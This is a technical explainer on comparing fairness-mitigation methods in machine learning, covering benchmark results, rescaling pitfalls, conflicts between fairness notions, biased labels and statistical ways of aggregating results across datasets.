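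The result of this check also depends on the fairness notion. The ACS income data has a large gap in selection rates but a small equalized odds violation, while KDDCensus has the opposite pattern. The sensitive attribute can matter just as much. For predicting wavy hair in CelebA, the parity gap is 34 points between genders and 10 points between age groups. The check therefore needs to cover each combination of dataset, attribute and notion that a team plans to use.

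A comparison also requires rerunning every method. Han and colleagues collected the accuracies reported on Adult in earlier papers and found differences of up to 17 percentage points, which they attribute to how the data was prepared and split. Comparing numbers copied from several papers would therefore mostly measure differences in data preparation and splitting.

Finally, a benchmark with many datasets may have few independent ones. The FFB's 14 datasets come from only eight sources, because five are prediction tasks from the American Community Survey (ACS) and three use labels from CelebA. A method that happens to suit ACS data could therefore do better than others on five datasets.

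### What the Fair Fairness Benchmark found

The full benchmark took 45,079 runs and 14,428 GPU hours. It covers gap regularisation, the prejudice remover, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), adversarial debiasing and LAFTR, and uses six performance measures and nine fairness measures. It includes ten tabular datasets and four image datasets, and Han and colleagues added a separate test on text.

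The pooled plots contain 27,568 runs from many datasets. So that these can share axes, each model's accuracy and fairness violation are divided by those of the unmitigated baseline, which puts the baseline at (1, 1) for every dataset. A model with 99% of the baseline's accuracy and 40% of its violation appears at (0.99, 0.40).

Han and colleagues conclude from these plots that HSIC has the best overall trade-off. Its advantage is clearest on tabular data, while on images both its accuracy and its fairness are relatively worse. Adversarial debiasing shows no consistent trade-off. HSIC had not been a popular baseline before. The benchmark is a good reason to include it in comparisons on tabular data, but a much weaker reason to prefer it on any particular dataset, because a pooled plot does not show which points belong together.

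### How rescaling can mislead

Dividing by the baseline's violation magnifies small changes when that violation is tiny. The baseline's parity gap by gender is 0.18 percentage points on ACS mobility and 16.67 on Adult. A change of 0.1 points, or ten people in a group of 10,000, is therefore 56% of the baseline's gap on ACS mobility but only 0.6% on Adult. In a plot that pools the datasets, the same change looks like a major success or failure on ACS mobility and is invisible on Adult.

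On ACS mobility, the divisor is mostly noise. Its standard deviation is 0.17 points, so a baseline run with a gap one standard deviation above the average would have a rescaled violation of 1.9, compared with 1.04 on Adult. If a pool includes datasets like ACS mobility, some of the scatter comes from the rescaling rather than the methods.

The accuracy axis has a similar problem. On the Bank data, a rule that predicts "no" for every client has a rescaled accuracy of 0.97, which looks like a small loss. Always predicting the larger class gives 0.88 on Adult and above 0.99 on ACS mobility.

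Plotting each dataset in its own panel, in the original units, avoids both problems. If a single plot is necessary, it should include only datasets that pass the screening and show lost accuracy as a share of the baseline's lead over the constant prediction. A loss of one percentage point is then about 10% of that lead on Adult and over a third on Bank.

Percentage reductions are another form of rescaling. Xiao and colleagues report that their pre-processing method reduced the demographic parity gap by 46.9% and the equal opportunity gap by 51.0% across ten tasks and six types of model. If such a figure is an average of per-task percentages, a task with almost no disparity counts as much as one with a severe disparity.

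### Rankings that change with the task

Chen and colleagues drew a separate Fairea line for every combination of task, model type and pair of measures, instead of using a common scale. A Fairea line shows the trade-off from randomly overwriting predictions. They tested 17 methods on eight tasks from five datasets, using logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and four neural networks. Most of the methods were pre- or post-processing. The in-processing ones were the prejudice remover, adversarial debiasing and two versions of the meta fair classifier, which takes a fairness measure as an input. Fairway combines pre-processing with a multi-objective search.

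Each run contributed a single point, so the results partly reflect where each method landed on its own curve. Even so, they show how much a ranking depends on the scoring rule. Reweighting did best by Fairea's regions. It was both fairer and more accurate than the original model in 27% of its runs, and had a good trade-off in another 50%. But when Chen and colleagues counted how often each method had the best result, Fairway led with 30% of scenarios, compared with 13% for reweighting.

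Both rankings are correct, because reweighting was seldom bad but also seldom the best. Reweighting is preferable for someone who must choose a method without testing it, but anyone who will test several and keep the best has more reason to try Fairway.

Fairway leads overall, but the results also differ greatly between tasks. The next table shows which method was best in the most scenarios for each task. The shares can add up to more than 100% because methods can tie.

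| Task and attribute | Most frequent winner | Its share | Fairway's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Prejudice remover and reject option classification | 20% each | 15% |
| Adult, race | Disparate impact remover | 46% | 9% |
| COMPAS, sex | Optimized pre-processing | 77% | 20% |
| COMPAS, race | Fairway | 66% | 66% |
| German credit, sex | Meta fair classifier | 63% | 61% |
| German credit, age | Meta fair classifier | 67% | 25% |
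| Bank, age | Calibrated equalized odds | 57% | 22% |
| Medical survey, race | Reject option classification | 39% | 18% |

The method that won most often overall was the most frequent winner on only one of the eight tasks. The version of calibrated equalized odds that targets false negative rates, a post-processing method, won most often on Bank but was best in only 7% of scenarios overall. On COMPAS, adversarial debiasing was among the best in 63% of scenarios when the sensitive attribute was race and in none when it was sex, even though both tasks used the same defendants.

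The results also depended on the model and the accuracy measure. Good trade-offs occurred in 39% of runs with logistic regression and 27% of runs with random forests. One version of reject option classification, which changes the least certain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group, had an average rank of 2 for balanced accuracy and 11 for plain accuracy.

### Methods judged on a notion they did not target

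Chen and colleagues tuned one version of reject option classification for demographic parity and another for equalized odds, so their results also show the effect of judging a method by a fairness notion it was not tuned for. The table gives the share of runs that were both less accurate and less fair than the original model.

| Version tuned for | Judged on demographic parity | Judged on equalized odds |
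|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1.3% | 22.6% |
| Equalized odds | 32.0% | 17.3% |

A reader who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that the parity version often fails. It almost never fails at its own task.

Judging a method on another fairness notion can mislead, even though violations of different notions often move together. Over all the methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between changes in the parity gap and changes in the average of the two equalized odds gaps. But parity and equal opportunity had a significant positive correlation in only 34 of 56 combinations of task and model. The gap in error rates often moved in the opposite direction to the other measures. A method that learns a representation without group information had an average rank of 2 on the parity gap and 15 on the error-rate gap.

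When the base rates α₁ and α₀ differ, meaning that the groups have different shares of truly positive people, the notions also conflict mathematically. If a classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly, with a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F in both groups, its parity gap is

|α₁ − α₀| × |T − F|

In Adult, 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income. A model with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% for both groups meets equalized odds exactly, but it has a demographic parity gap of 0.20 × 0.55, or 11 percentage points. To close that gap while keeping the men's rates unchanged, the model has to select 22% of each group. If the women's true positive rate stays at 60%, their false positive rate has to rise from 5% to 17%, which violates equalized odds.

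Both violations disappear only when T equals F, as shown in the section on baselines, and accuracy then cannot exceed that of a constant prediction, by the lemma of Chai and colleagues. In the example, changing a random half of the positive predictions to "no" halves the parity gap to 5.5 points and preserves equalized odds. If a quarter of all people have a high income, this lowers accuracy from 86% to 81%. Removing the gap entirely lowers accuracy to 75%, the same as always predicting "no".

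Chai and colleagues also plot two fairness notions against each other. For a given minimum accuracy, they calculate the lowest possible parity gap at each level of equalized odds violation. On Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, these curves fall clearly as long as the required accuracy is above that of a constant prediction, so accepting a larger violation of equalized odds allows a smaller parity gap. As the required accuracy decreases, the curves move towards a parity gap of zero and the two notions conflict less.

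Each curve bends at a point where no other result with the same accuracy improves both notions. Chai and colleagues suggest judging methods that target both notions by their distance from this point, rather than expecting both violations to be near zero. This standard is sensible, but the point may be unreachable because the curves come from the same kind of calculation as the paper's accuracy ceiling.

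The accuracy ceiling, which was almost flat for equalized odds, falls noticeably for demographic parity as the limit tightens. A parity method that loses two points of accuracy may therefore be closer to the best possible result than an equalized odds method that loses one, so each notion needs its own ranking. If a method can target several notions, the team should retrain it for each. Otherwise, the table should name the notion the method was built for next to its result.

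### Recent studies with different winners

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 confirm that which method does best depends on the fairness notion. In *FairRF*, d'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues (2026) search for random forest settings and changes to the training data that give good combinations of accuracy and demographic parity. They compared the result with established methods on eight combinations of dataset and attribute, repeating each experiment on 20 data splits, and counted how often each method produced a non-dominated result. Reweighting with logistic regression led for demographic parity, and a post-processing method with random forests led for equalized odds. No method clearly led for equal opportunity.

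The equalized odds result needs some caution because the paper's formula averages the two gaps with their signs. If a model favours men by 0.10 in the true positive rate and women by 0.10 in the false positive rate, the average is zero, although the model violates equalized odds. Chen and colleagues also use the name "average odds difference", but they take absolute values first and would report 0.10.

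Saini and colleagues compared weights from an evolutionary search with standard reweighting and with equal weights, using random forests on 11 datasets. The table gives the number of datasets on which the evolved weights had a significantly higher hypervolume than both alternatives.

| Performance measure | Demographic parity | False negative fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
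| AUC | 7 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

False negative fairness is close to equal opportunity, but it weights each group's deviation by how common the group's positive members are. Reporting only accuracy and demographic parity would have made the evolved weights look best in nearly every comparison.

Standard reweighting did not differ significantly from equal weights in this study, although it performed well in the other two. The type of model may explain part of the disagreement. Saini and colleagues used only random forests, which had the fewest good trade-offs of the models in the study by Chen and colleagues. Reweighting led the FairRF comparison when combined with logistic regression. The studies also differ in their datasets and scores, so this explanation remains a guess until someone varies only the model.

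### Aligning groups and outputs

Two methods that target the same fairness notion can still solve different problems. For example, one may accept only two groups while another handles every combination of sex and race, or one may adjust scores while another adjusts decisions. Defrance and colleagues' benchmark, ABCFair, separates what a method can optimise from what the user needs.

It supplies the sensitive attributes in binary, parallel and intersectional form, and configures each method for the required form and fairness notion where the method allows it. It then evaluates every model on all three forms and seven notions, using both scores and decisions. For each limit on the fairness violation, it reports the best performance among the fairness-strength settings that stay within the limit. It averages results over five seeds, each with a different data split.

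The next table shows some results, in percent, for predicting public health coverage with two groups. The violation is the largest relative deviation from the overall selection rate or average score. Without a fairness method, the model has an AUC of 81.2% and an accuracy of 78.8%, with violations of 0.046 on scores and 0.11 on decisions. The norm penalty comes from fairret, a library of fairness penalties by the same research group.

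| Method | AUC, score violation below 0.01 | Accuracy, decision violation below 0.01 | Accuracy, decision violation below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm penalty (fairret) | 81.2 | Not reached | 78.8 |
| Prejudice remover | 81.2 | Not reached | 78.9 |
| LAFTR | 65.4 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Exponentiated-gradient reduction | 70.5 | 49.6 | 72.3 |
| Group thresholds | 69.5 | 78.8 | 78.8 |

When fairness is measured on scores, the penalties lose nothing and group thresholds look poor. When it is measured on decisions, group thresholds lose nothing under the strict limit, which the penalties never meet, and the two approaches tie under the looser limit. Averaging the three columns would hide these differences.

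The reduction's low results probably have another cause. Even with a limit of 0.10, just below the violation of the model without a fairness method, the reduction reached only 72.3% accuracy, more than six points below the baseline. This gap suggests a mismatch in the underlying model or its training, so the table is weak evidence of how the reduction would compare if it started from the same baseline.

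ABCFair also shows that methods can do well on fairness notions they do not target. The prejudice remover targets demographic parity, but it kept an AUC of 81.2% under the strictest equal opportunity limit for two groups. For intersectional groups, its AUC fell to 78.3%, compared with 81.1% for a fairret penalty that can target equal opportunity. The different target does not explain the whole gap, because the prejudice remover was two points behind the fairret penalty on intersectional demographic parity too.

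### Labels that are themselves biased

All these comparisons measure accuracy against the recorded labels. If the labels are biased, a model can lose measured accuracy by becoming more correct.

Suppose two groups each have 100 students, and 60 in each group pass a course. A teacher predicts every result correctly except for 20 students in the second group, who pass although the teacher expected them to fail. A model that learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions exactly has an accuracy of 100% against those predictions but 90% against the real results, and its parity gap is 20 points. A fair model that also predicts a pass for those 20 students has no parity gap, and its accuracy is 90% against the teacher's predictions and 100% against the real results.

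Defrance and colleagues tested this with a dataset of 856 students, labeled with both people's guesses about how the students would perform and how they actually performed. They trained the models on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the guesses, as usual, but more accurate when tested on the actual outcomes. The methods with the better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the outcomes, so someone relying on the usual curve would have chosen the wrong method.

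The experiment is good evidence that biased labels can create an apparent trade-off, but it does not show that most trade-offs arise this way. It uses one small dataset, and with 200 students in a test set, an accuracy of 78% has a standard error of about three percentage points. Averaging over five overlapping splits only partly reduces this error. Defrance and colleagues also consider the actual outcomes less biased, but not free of bias.

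The gain also depends on which students a method moves. If it equalises the pass rates in the example by passing 20 students who really failed, accuracy against the real results drops to 80%. Demographic parity also conflicts with accuracy when the true base rates differ, even if the labels are perfect. Defrance and colleagues report that the ACS tasks have no label bias of this kind, but performance still fell as the fairness limits tightened.

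If a more trustworthy set of labels exists, even for a few hundred people, a team should plot the curve once with each set. Otherwise, the team should say who produced its labels and which group those labels are likely to disadvantage.

### Ways to combine results

Suppose a team compares methods D and E at a fixed violation budget on five datasets. The table shows how many percentage points of error each method adds to the baseline.

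| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| E | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

By **win counts**, D wins on four datasets and loses on one. Win counts ignore the size of each win, so they don't show how badly D fails on dataset 5. The average does include that failure, but dataset 5 alone then decides the result. Win counts also need a rule for ties, because a lead of 0.2 points may be smaller than the noise.

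D also has the better **average rank**, 1.2 against 1.8, but average ranks can change when the team adds other methods. Suppose it adds four versions of a third method, which rank below both D and E on the first four datasets but between them on dataset 5. D now ranks sixth on dataset 5, so its average rank becomes 2.0, while E's stays at 1.8. E is now ahead, although neither method's results have changed. Benchmarks often include several versions of one algorithm. Chen and colleagues, for instance, entered three versions each of two post-processing methods.

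Researchers often test average ranks with the Friedman test, which asks whether the ranks differ more than they would if every ordering were equally likely on each dataset. With N datasets, k methods and average ranks Rⱼ, the statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ Σⱼ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)² / 4 ]

The Friedman statistic is 4.2 for three methods with average ranks of 1.6, 1.9 and 2.5 on ten datasets. This is below 6.0, the usual 5% threshold for three methods, so the differences in rank could easily be due to chance. A significant result shows only that the methods are not all equivalent, so the team still needs pairwise tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, to find which methods differ.

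The test also requires independent datasets. Saini and colleagues applied it separately to each dataset, using 20 repetitions with new splits, and followed it with corrected pairwise tests. This is a reasonable way to test whether the methods differ on that dataset, but it does not show what would happen on a new one. To find that out, the team should first average the repetitions so that each dataset counts once. Five datasets are then too few, because even if D won on all five, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.06.

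A rank test can also hide differences between types of data. If D beats E on ten tabular datasets and loses to E on four image datasets, D's average rank is 1.3 and it looks like the better choice, but E is better for someone who works with images. This is a realistic concern, since HSIC has weaker results on images in the FFB.

**Pooled scores** combine hypervolumes or other scores from all the datasets. Saini and colleagues pooled scores using a statistical model that gives each dataset its own average level. They confirmed that the benefit of evolved weights depends on the fairness notion, which is more informative than a single average. However, the model assumes that the benefit for a given fairness notion is the same on every dataset, so it cannot reveal a dataset where the order of the methods reverses. Letting the benefit vary between datasets would fix this, although 11 datasets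 would give only a rough estimate of the variation.

Counting non-dominated results over all datasets is another kind of pooling. It favours methods with many models, so each method needs the same limit on the number of models.

**Per-dataset reporting** omits the least information, because it gives both methods' errors and an interval for their difference for every dataset, notion and budget. But with 14 datasets, three notions and two budgets, there are 84 comparisons, and about four would be significant at the 5% level even if the methods were equally good. A reader could also pick out the favourable rows. Choosing the main notion and budget in advance reduces both problems, and an average rank beneath the full table can then summarise the results.

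### When a claim of overall dominance is justified

To claim that one method dominates another overall, a team has to show that the first method is never clearly worse, not just that it is better on average. The team should choose the datasets, fairness notions, groups, type of output and range of violation budgets before training, and give both methods the same baseline and tuning budget.

It then needs a margin, for example 0.5 percentage points of error. On every dataset and at every budget in the range, the interval for the difference should rule out that the winner is worse by more than this margin. These tests need no correction for multiple comparisons because all of them must succeed. The winner must also be better at one or more budgets on at least one dataset, and that test does need a correction because the team has many chances to find a difference. If one method cannot reach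 a budget that the other can, it fails at that budget.

Few published comparisons come close to this standard. Cruz and Hardt's test of group thresholds comes closer than a pooled ranking because it reports 11 scenarios separately over the full range of violations, but it covers only equalized odds on tabular data.

The team can often make a narrower, more useful claim. For D and E, it could report that D had about 0.2 points less error than E on four datasets and 4.8 points more on the fifth. It should then look for how the fifth dataset differs, such as a very small group or a larger difference in base rates, and test on new data whether that difference explains the result.
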